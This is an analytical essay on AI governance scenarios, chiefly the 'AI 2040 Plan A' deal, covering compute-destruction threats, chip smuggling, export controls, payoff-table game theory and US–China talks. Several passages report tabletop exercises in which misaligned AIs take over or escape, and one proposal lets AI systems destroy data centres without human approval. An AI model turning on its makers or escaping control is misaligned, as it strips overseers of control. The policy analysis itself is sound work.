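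Punishment might not stop the cheating country, which could copy its best model elsewhere before the data centres are destroyed. Each country would also keep some older chips in storage. Most of those are American, so by Davidson's figures, destroying the data centres would reduce China's computing power from about half that of the United States to a tenth. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the late 2030s would mean most of the physical economy.

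They would also have to act fast. Davidson calculates that the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Using that estimate, Davidson finds that an explosion that would last a year without this growth would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so a cabinet that deliberated over a weekend could be too late. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the economy, and both governments would have to trust the systems.

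Kokotajlo, when asked about a bluff, describes how one might succeed. A new American president favours AI, and companies argue plausibly that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but are unwilling to wreck their economies over a danger that will probably not happen. The United States goes ahead, and everyone else hopes for the best. Kokotajlo argues that this would still be better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and other governments would have held back only because the risk seemed fairly low.

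That defends Plan A as a recommendation, but the plan's predictions hold only if the threat keeps working through several changes of leader. Davidson would rather limit the number of chips at first and let AI improve through better software, so that there would be less to destroy. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Larsen says a version of Plan A that limits chips would be easier to enforce.

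### Privacy rules without an enforcer

Plan A leaves a gap in its protection of ordinary users, according to the same critique. Monitors would tap the cables inside data centres, so governments could technically read almost everything people ask an AI. The plan sets aside some computing power for services that keep no record of users' questions. It caps this fully private share at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, with weaker privacy guarantees for another 100 million and none for up to 100 billion.

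The critic points out that nothing makes governments respect even these limits. Users couldn't tell whether someone was reading their questions. The American government is best placed to punish an American agency for spying on Americans, and China would have little reason to destroy data centres on Americans' behalf. A government could also drop the privacy rules without affecting the rest of the deal.

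A member of the Plan A team replied that surveillance would probably be worse under every alternative except a complete halt, because Plan A spreads advanced AI among more companies and countries and lets the public see how companies train it. He added that the plan would still work with much more private use. He granted that governments could start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but said the other plans have the same problem. His reply defends the choice of plan, but the privacy rules still have no enforcer. They remain a hope unless someone adds one, such as a court that can inspect the monitoring equipment.

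### What happened to export controls

Alexander writes that something like Plan A's control of the chip supply already exists. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces these restrictions, had a budget of about $191 million in 2024 for all controlled products, from aircraft parts to chemicals. As recently as 2025, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Auditors should look for newer figures, but the bureau is small for the amount of trade it has to monitor.

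*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces several routes that the chips take to China. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts. Trade records from 2023 to 2025 show 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Kondi counted only chips that public documents explicitly mention, so the figures show that the routes exist but are a poor measure of how much passes through them.

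Estimates of the total are far larger. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) cites a report that one intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* repeats analysts' claim of up to 1.5 million. If Chinese officials also couldn't locate the 240,000 chips, those alone would match the full 1.5 percent of China's stock that can go missing under Plan A, though many of them will be worn out or outdated by 2029.

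The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows how hard it can be even to establish that someone has broken a rule. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, or about 24 times the bureau's annual budget. In late 2025, Nvidia, which had sold the chips, audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all the rest. But two of the eight data centre operators it had told officials about said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A year after the audit, outsiders still can't tell whether the other 50,000 chips went to China or sat in a warehouse.

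Even good evidence of who used a chip may not show that anyone broke the law. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of Chinese models, the numbers that training produces. Six models from four companies, all released since April 2026, contain patterns that match Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies match an older generation. This supports the suspicion that the companies trained on Blackwell chips but does not prove it. Even if they did, they might have rented the chips abroad, which was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

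The United States narrowed this exception on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule gives officials a clearer offence to punish, but they must also find out who is renting computers in other countries, possibly through a chain of shell companies. The rule is less than three weeks old, so nobody can know yet how well it works. An auditor could use the number of licence applications and penalties over the next year as signposts.

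Smuggling is weaker evidence against Plan A than it may seem, because export controls are one-sided and the Chinese government has had little reason to help enforce them. Under Plan A, it would have promised to declare its chips and could order Chinese companies to cooperate. Kokotajlo still sees smuggling as a threat to any deal, because China might sincerely want one but be unable to say where its own chips are, leading the Americans to suspect a secret project. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them. Whether governments can find nearly every chip in 2029, as Plan A assumes, therefore depends partly on what they do about smuggling before then.

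### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

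It will be easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor and whom to blame if it hasn't. But because the commitments are voluntary, breaking one is not in itself an offence. A company that missed the deadline might annoy the president or lose government business, and that risk could be reason enough to comply, especially as an auditor costs little compared with training a model. Enforcement will be harder later, when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that the company wants to release. The company could then gain billions of dollars by ignoring the auditor, and it would face no fixed penalty for doing so.

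The companies must also hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so a company could hire one before knowing exactly what the audit has to cover. If all six companies meet both deadlines, that will be evidence that they keep promises that are easy to fulfill and visible to outsiders. A scenario in which they delay a profitable model because of the accord needs further evidence that they would do so.

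### Rules that everybody ignores

Some authors make the opposite mistake and have companies or states ignore a rule without explaining why. This is also a claim about gains, penalties and the chance of punishment, even though it can seem realistic. Suppose a scenario has a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion disregard the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be €600 million. If the company expects a 50 percent chance of paying it, ignoring the law makes sense only if compliance would cost more than €300 million. Compliance might cost that much if the law delayed a very profitable model, but the author should say so.

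Compliance can also be high where inspections are rare. The American tax agency audits very few people, yet it estimates that taxpayers fail to report only about 1 percent of their wages. Wages are nearly impossible to hide because employers also report them and withhold the tax. For income that nobody else reports, the figure is about 55 percent. When a scenario says that "nobody obeyed the reporting law", its auditor should therefore ask whether anyone else in the story has the same information. Chip makers know what they sold and electricity companies know how much power a data centre uses, so a developer would have trouble hiding a very large training run from a government that collected both sets of records.

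Rules that some people evade can also have large effects. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to restricted chips. A scenario that treats export controls as irrelevant because chips are smuggled would miss a delay of that size.

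In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas after the leak, but they seem to have no effect, and readers never learn whether anyone answers them. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that Congress would be too slow, and the record supports this. When two former White House advisers ignored subpoenas from the committee investigating the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, juries convicted them 10 and 19 months later. OpenBrain's executives could have refused to testify and still finished Agent-4's successor long before a trial.

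## Coordination: what scenarios assume about agreement

Congress can pass a law that binds OpenBrain, though it would probably do so too late. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so any rule for both depends on coordination. They have to reach an agreement and keep it, though each might gain by leaving.

A scenario that includes a treaty usually merges three assumptions: that some deal exists which both sides prefer to no deal, that they can reach it in time, and that it lasts. Each of these has failed in nuclear diplomacy. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and probably no terms would have suited both. By early 1963, both countries wanted to limit nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered up to three inspections a year and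 the United States asked for seven. A number in between might have been acceptable to both, but they never agreed on one, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme met the first two assumptions but did not last, because the United States left it in 2018.

A fourth hidden assumption is that a state acts as a single decision-maker. An example is the statement that "the United States" signed the Iran deal and then left it, when Barack Obama's government signed the deal and Donald Trump's abandoned it.

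### How one number makes a race look inevitable

Suppose two governments each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one government, and the same table applies to the other.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

If the other government holds back, a government gets 4 by racing instead of 3. If the other races, it gets 1 by racing instead of 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

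Racing alone is worth 4 only if the winner controls its AI. Suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

The best choice now depends on what the other government will do. If q is the chance that it holds back, then holding back is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 2q + 1 × (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back pays when

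3q > q + 1, that is, when q > ½.

This is an assurance game. Each government wants to hold back if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will.

The payoff of 2 for racing alone could come from a victory worth 4 and a 50 percent chance of losing control, which is worth nothing. If the chance of losing control is 30 percent, racing alone is worth 2.8, and a government would need to be 83 percent sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. At 25 percent or less, a government again does at least as well by racing, whatever its rival does. A scenario writer can therefore make a race look inevitable or avoidable by changing one assumption about technology, without mentioning diplomacy.

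The two games also call for different treaties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by cheating even if it trusts its rival completely, so the treaty needs penalties. In an assurance game, the treaty only needs to provide good evidence that each side is holding back. Two governments in an assurance game may still race if each expects the other to, so a race doesn't prove that holding back was never in anyone's interest.

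According to the Center for American Progress (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This argument fits either table, since racing is the better choice in both when the rival is sure to race. An auditor can tell which table applies by asking whether the speaker would pause if China did. If the answer is yes, the obstacle is the speaker's belief that China won't pause, which evidence could change.

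### Which game the scenarios assume

The President in the race ending of *AI 2027* acts as if victory were worth 4, turning down China's concessions because the President expects to win and keep control. *AI 2027* presents this as a mistake. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told 80,000 Hours that under current conditions AIs will more likely than not turn on their makers. By the calculation above, that makes racing alone worth less than 2. The race in the story therefore depends on a false belief about the payoffs, and an auditor should ask what could have corrected it in time.

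In Plan A, leaders sign partly because they have come to fear losing control, as in an assurance game. But the terms assume that each side will cheat if it can, as in a prisoner's dilemma. That assumption is prudent, though it makes the deal more intrusive than two frightened governments might need, and so perhaps harder to sign.

The Centre for Future Generations defines a US–China race as one in which both governments seek a decisive strategic advantage, which comes close to assuming a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's May 2026 report *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, as Fudan University describes it, warns that Chinese labs could exploit gaps in export controls to come within a few months of American models. Narrowing the lead this way matters most if being ahead is very valuable. *AI as Normal Technology* fits neither payoff table well, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect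 anyone to gain much by being first.

People in the same room can disagree about the payoffs, as players did in RAND's game about a Chinese crash programme.

### When a state is many people

A payoff table gives each country one set of payoffs, but the people who decide for the country have their own interests. A pause that is good for the country over ten years may be bad for a president who faces an election in two years.

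In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Bill Clinton signed a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as Obama did with Iran, but the next president can leave it just as easily. If a scenario assumes a deal is reached quickly in this way, the deal is also less likely to last.

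Friedman lists others whose cooperation Plan A needs. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, courts decide property claims, Congress controls spending, and the states influence energy and construction. Friedman also argues that Plan A assumes America can command its industry as China does and China is as open to auditors as America is. China can direct companies and allocate land and power, but it is much less suited to truthfully disclosing work linked to its military. This is a useful check on any scenario that assumes inspectors will get access once Beijing agrees.

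Agencies within a government can also work at cross purposes. The Commerce Department's rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen to discuss AI safety and other issues. The timing may have been deliberate pressure, or the department may have followed its own timetable. Chinese officials would have to guess which, and a negotiator who mistakes bureaucratic routine for strategy may reject an acceptable deal.

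Changes of leader matter most to a plan that runs from 2029 to 2040. The United States will hold presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, and Xi would turn 87 in 2040, so China will probably change leaders too. If, for illustration, the deal had an 80 percent chance of surviving each of these three events, it would have a 51 percent chance of surviving all three. The AI Futures Project's own estimate is similar. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, reports a roughly 50 percent chance that such a deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and treats this as a bigger risk than a secret project.

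Kokotajlo's team has run about ten tabletop exercises that begin with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. In one, the governments restricted computing power for several years without learning much about alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalled that something like this had happened roughly twice.

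How long a deal lasts also affects which plan is best. Kokotajlo said that if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades, he might prefer to shut down advanced AI development altogether. The assumption that agreements decay is therefore a main reason why Plan A keeps developing AI instead of stopping.

### The terms of Plan A's deal

In Plan A, a new president takes office in 2029 after an election dominated by AI and proposes a joint regime to China. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the governments first declare their computing power, then pause new training runs, negotiate for a long time, and resume training under shared rules. The main terms affect the two countries differently.

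| Term | What the United States gives up | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No rapid intelligence explosion | A chance to turn its lead into dominance | A chance to overtake by automating research |
| Publication of frontier AI research | Its companies' secrets, the most valuable in the world | Secrecy about its own research |
| Inspection of data centres | Control over who sees inside them | The same, under a more secretive government |
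| A shared ceiling on AI capabilities, which both raise together | Freedom to move first | Freedom to catch up faster than the ceiling rises |

Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator. The United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout, while Chinese companies gain access to American algorithms. In the mid-2030s, both countries pause AI development at about the level of top human experts until they can make stronger AI safe. The threat of mutually assured compute destruction backs the arrangement.

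Other countries join within a year or two and form the Consortium. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team "sort of handwave over" how those negotiations go and how much power each country gets. Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have important parts of the chip supply chain, would bargain hard over their security and profits. Canada and Mongolia would also have to accept a rival power's data centres on their land. Kokotajlo answers that if Canada refuses, some other country will want the money and influence. This seems plausible for data centre sites, but Taiwan's chip factories would be harder to replace.

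Kokotajlo offers Americans three reasons to sign an agreement, and thinks any one of them should be enough. They might lose control of their AI, one person or company might use it to take over the country, or rivals who expect to be overpowered might start a war. The second should worry even a president, who could lose that struggle to a chief executive. He thinks Chinese leaders may sign because they also begin to fear losing control, or because they realise they won't catch up.

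He thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet and believe time is on their side, and that they won't want a deal while they hold both views. He still guesses that the United States is less likely to want one, because the country in the lead is tempted to keep going.

The argument from losing has a weakness, which is that it gives the country that is behind a reason to sign and the country that is ahead a reason not to. It could persuade both only if each were unsure of winning. But fear of losing control can motivate both at the same time, so the deal probably depends on that fear more than on anything else in the plan.

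The AI Futures Project doesn't present the deal as likely. A summary published with the interview says the authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance of something like Plan A happening, and Friedman gives 3 to 15 percent. Taking the higher range and a 50 percent chance that the deal lasts ten years in good order, the chance of getting and keeping it would be 2.5 to 10 percent. These low odds are not an objection to recommending the deal, but a forecast based on the later chapters needs to account for them.

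### Settling disputes by telephone

The scenario describes one dispute in detail. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Because research is public, everyone soon knows. Such a system could be very profitable, but it could also gain new abilities after safety testing. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US President calls Xi, they bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, countries in the scenario ban whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe.

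*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the July 2026 critique, bases its main objection on this episode. Its argument has four steps, some stronger than others.

**An agreement should narrow the bargaining.** Countries sign many agreements to avoid the result that raw power would give them. The critic's example is the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes, but that procedure also depends on powerful countries. The organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments.

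**Governments won't sign without a procedure for handling disputes.** Each country would be leaving much of its economy open to attack by its rival, so it would want to know what steps come between a disagreement and the destruction of its data centres. The critic asks whether the plan would lead to regular confrontations like the Cuban Missile Crisis. This is the strongest step in the argument, because it means that a gap in the plan's later years might stop the deal from ever beginning.

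The difficulty of finding a procedure that suits both Washington and Beijing helps explain the gap. Anything that suited one would tend not to suit the other, and a body with two members has no tiebreaker, since neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote. Such a body is still possible. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a two-member standing commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms treaties, but it was slow. In 1983, the Americans discovered a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences, and Moscow didn't admit the violation until 1989. Even if a six-year delay is tolerable for a radar, it is too long for an AI that learns on the job.

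Power doesn't make people wise, so even if the two leaders always reached a compromise, it might not be safe. The critic points out that the authors distrust the incentives of competing companies but don't examine those of the body that would replace them.

A member of the Plan A team replied that anyone with a better structure should propose it, and that the team would adopt it if it worked. The critic answered that the loose structure itself made leaders less likely to sign, because they would be accepting a definite danger to their economies in return for protection from a vague one.

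Kokotajlo defended the looseness at greater length to 80,000 Hours. He expects shouting at first and hopes a more formal process will develop from it, with technical experts making the judgements. His model is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries had been close to enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Hundreds of their officials then coordinated constantly, while each country kept spying on the other.

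The comparison is good evidence that rivals can start cooperating quickly when they are frightened enough, but it gives little reason to expect the cooperation to last. The wartime alliance faced an enemy whose armies everyone could see, and it fell apart within a few years of victory. Plan A needs its alliance to last about 11 years against a danger that experts dispute and that will become less visible the better the plan works.

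### Whether China would see a need

The critique's other political objection is to Plan A's expectation that China will want a deal because it would otherwise fall behind and lose its power. This expectation holds only if the American lead in AI, which the critic put at perhaps eight months, persists or grows, a lead of that size is decisive, and China's leaders believe both things before it is too late. The critic doubts all three, and notes that China leads in electric cars, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and electricity generation. A confident, rising power would need a great deal of persuading to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history.

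The Plan A team member conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but said the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind generally does. The critic accepted this. The reply supports the assumption that at least one side would want a deal, but not that both would.

The public evidence about Chinese views is mixed. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared losing. But MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements that take the dangers seriously, including some from Yi Zeng, a prominent researcher who signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. In essays from Tsinghua University, Xiao, Sun and colleagues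 argue for cooperation with the United States on AI safety. However, MIRI favours halting advanced AI, so it has a reason to look for such signals, and researchers who worry about AI don't decide which agreements China signs.

### Terms that suit both sides

Perhaps no terms would be acceptable to both countries, however well they understood the danger. Friedman warns that Washington would reject the concessions China wants. Beijing, in turn, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Some of the plan's online critics also argue that China might accept equality but would never sign a deal that made it second.

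An invented example shows what this claim requires. Suppose the whole future is worth 100 points to the United States and China together, and a race would destroy 30 of them on average through war or accidents. Without a deal, the United States expects 50 points and China expects 20. Any split that gives the United States more than 50 and China more than 20 leaves both better off. But if China thinks its position will improve with time and expects 55 without a deal, the two expectations add up to 105, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. Overconfidence on either side can therefore make a good deal impossible. Rivalry can too, because if each country cares only about being ahead of the other, any gain for one is a loss for the other.

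In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that acceptable terms would at best be difficult to find, and that there are probably none if China insists on full equality from the start. But he points out that peace treaties and other agreements often contain concessions that had looked impossible beforehand. He thinks that two sides often reach agreement when both have a lot to gain.

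He is right about the history. In 1981, Ronald Reagan proposed that the superpowers give up all their medium-range land-based missiles, and many experts thought he had designed the offer to fail. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty on those lines in 1987. But such a list includes only signed deals. The 1946 plan for atomic energy also looked impossible and proved to be. An auditor using this argument would need to know how many apparently impossible deals were never made, and what distinguished the ones that were. In the missile case, a new Soviet leader made much of the difference, so a similar story should specify what plays that part.

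Disagreement about the future can also help negotiators. Buterin suggested that people who disagree about AI agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an exceptionally severe pandemic, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Those who expect no such disasters could accept the agreement because they think they will never have to act on it. Governments could do the same. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since people have often crossed what they once called obvious red lines.

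### Stories in which nobody can agree

Authors who rule out agreement should also say which part of it fails. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China wants a deal badly enough to offer unprecedented concessions, so the obstacle is the American President's confidence. That assumption is more specific than "great powers don't cooperate", and also more fragile, because a frightening test result might overturn it in a week.

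Others expect the deal to fail after the signing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China would sign limits on AI and make sure nobody in China obeyed them, as it says Germany did after the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises talking but signing nothing, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as warnings. Those cases show that states cheat, but the biological convention had no inspectors. The 1987 missile treaty, which lasted until 2019, put inspectors at factory gates, and both sides destroyed the missiles they had declared. A scenario in which cheating makes every treaty worthless should explain why inspections wouldn't help.

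The wider record of arms control better supports pessimism. Uppsala University (2026) ranks arms control agreements by how members check compliance, from independent verification through self-reporting and consultation to no mechanism. Nearly 40 percent have no mechanism, and verification has declined for thirty years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. A scenario that includes an AI treaty with strong inspections therefore assumes a practice that is less common than it used to be.

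Time is the other common obstacle. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, a forum essay, uses five groups of earlier cases to estimate that a signed agreement would take about four years after leaders become alarmed, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight years. If leaders became alarmed during the 2028 election, they would probably be too late to sign a full treaty in 2029. Plan A partly avoids this problem by pausing first and negotiating afterwards. Preparation also helps. The powers signed the 1963 test ban ten months after the Cuban crisis, but they had been negotiating since 1958.

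In about 100 exercises run by the AI Futures Project, most of which began with the race in *AI 2027*, the United States and China agreed on a radical shutdown many times, though in a minority of games. They usually agreed too late, after an AI had already escaped. Players of Intelligence Rising cooperated less, and when they did cooperate, someone usually defected. Neither result is strong evidence about real governments, but together they suggest that the timing of an agreement deserves as much attention as whether one happens.

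A race scenario may also assume that restraint is useless unless it is mutual. Kokotajlo has moved away from this view and now wishes Plan A had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He argues that a country is more convincing when it has already made sacrifices, and that slowing American companies would slow China too because Chinese companies copy so much from them. In the tables above, this would raise the payoff from holding back while the other country races. If that payoff rose from 0 to anything above 1, holding back would be the better choice in the assurance game whatever China did. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government would still gain by racing against a rival that held back.

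Countries can also make progress without matching each other's rules, so a scenario without a treaty can still include cooperation. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China exchange some information about threats and testing so that each gets better at building AI safely.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in autumn 2026

Recent talks between the US and China provide some evidence. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that, shortly before the leaders met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) says that they agreed at the summit to set up a channel for these warnings and to speed up work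 on military crisis communications. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a weaker result, saying the leaders agreed only to continue a dialogue and discuss the channel. The American trade representative said there were no specific new developments on AI. Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

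Before the next meeting, Bessent said the two countries would use a new dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create the direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a government can decline to communicate during a crisis, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

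Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

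These talks count against any scenario in which the two governments can't discuss AI. The governments met three times in 2026 and moved from a proposed warning system to a shared principle in two months. But nothing they have announced requires either country to train a smaller model or admit an inspector. The result is consultation at most on Uppsala's scale, and both governments could have agreed to it while intending to race. A stronger signpost for Plan A would be one government making a concession, such as letting the other's experts test a model before its release.

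### Companies that slow down alone

AI companies face a similar choice, with more players and smaller leads. In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 of their employees asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Until somebody imposes a slowdown on everyone, a company gives up little by supporting one. These statements therefore fit an assurance game but don't prove that the companies are in one.

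A delay at Anthropic is better evidence. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The top American companies are so close together that a company could lose its lead in six weeks. The delay is therefore a small counterexample to any scenario in which no company ever holds back unless its rivals do.

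In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Such a small effect makes sense when other companies keep training and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. A scenario writer who has one responsible company delay dangerous capabilities by several months would therefore need to explain why its competitors waited.

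Amodei seems to see the same limit. He opposes a general pause but wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Until such a law exists, the most informative signpost would be a second leading company delaying its training in response to Anthropic's delay.

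## How forecasters can show which assumptions matter

An outside auditor has to guess which of a scenario's claims its authors meant seriously. The authors could save readers much of this work by saying which ones. The argument over Plan A in July 2026 was partly about whether it had made this clear.

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to critique drafts part-time, then asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside the scenario. It did not review them first. His essay, *Selective Optimism*, calls Plan A an "optimistic forecast", which is neither a prediction nor a set of recommendations. Readers can't tell which parts the authors want, which they are indifferent to, and which they dislike but included for realism.

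Ngo's main example is the ending, in which humanity hands control to AI systems in 2040, only two years after a chapter in which alignment has become a science. The ending could be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to aim for. Ngo would want a far slower handover, so that ordinary people could understand it and consent, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. If so, they chose 2040 as a concession to what they think is feasible, though the title makes it look like a goal. Ngo fears that such concessions make better outcomes seem politically impossible, because even people known for their caution now appear to want rapid progress.

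Ngo had advised removing every date after the deal. Mowshowitz disagrees, predicting that critics would then have complained about the missing dates. The dates let an auditor work out that the deal has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Marking the later dates as illustrative would have kept that check and answered most of Ngo's objection.

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, made a broader criticism with nine objections, which the AI Futures Project quotes in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier dislikes scenarios because they fix some assumptions in advance, so readers have to argue within the scenario's framework, and because "they blur the descriptive, predictive, and normative statements into one big story". He adds that it is not very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome.

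The group replied that designing a coherent scenario is very hard, since ideas it liked often turned out to conflict with other parts of the story. That is believable, but many different futures are coherent, and authors can still choose the one they prefer. The group mostly conceded the criticism about blurring. It wished it had done better, but called the problem inherent in the format and argued that ordinary policy papers are worse because their authors can avoid making any real claims about the future.

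The group also pointed to "Plan A Assumptions", one of 17 supplements on the scenario's website, written partly to clear up this confusion. The supplement separates the aspirational parts of the story from the realistic ones. Larsen refers readers to it when they raise Ngo's complaint, and has invited other writers to write new scenarios that vary anything it describes. This is more than most scenario authors offer, but the labels are on a different page from the story, so people read the claims without them.

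In the comments below the reply to Krier, a member of the team suggested that nearly the whole dispute was about one assumption, that AI far more intelligent than humans is possible and would transform the economy. A reader answered that they believed in such AI but still doubted the proposals. A scenario should state an assumption this important at the top, so that readers can tell whether it explains their disagreement.

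### Four labels

The AI Futures Project labels its story as a whole as a recommendation whose effects are predictions, but this leaves the status of many claims unclear. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that the story simply assumes America is wise, so an American decision in 2036 is hardly a prediction, even though it comes long after the deal. Authors could avoid this confusion by labelling individual claims, using four categories.

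| Label | What the author is claiming | What would count against it | Example from Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | This would happen, given the events before it | Evidence that something else would happen | Other countries try to thwart America when they have reason to |
| Recommendation | Somebody should do this | High costs or a better alternative | AI companies publish their research |
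| Hope | The ending needs this, but it may not be likely and nobody can simply decide on it | Evidence that it is close to impossible | American leaders keep choosing well until 2040 |
| Story detail | Only that the story needed something specific here | Proof that the ending depends on it | The exact size of the citizen's dividend |

The dividend is a share of the fees that companies pay to use chips and robots. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide by a Japanese consultant, it starts at $45,000 per American adult in 2032, when the economy grows by about 50 percent, and reaches about $1 million by 2035. *AI 2040* presents these numbers as uncertain and expresses confidence only that AI would make governments very rich. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, nevertheless focused on the growth figure, which he thought close to fantasy. Mowshowitz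 also finds the figures too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth.

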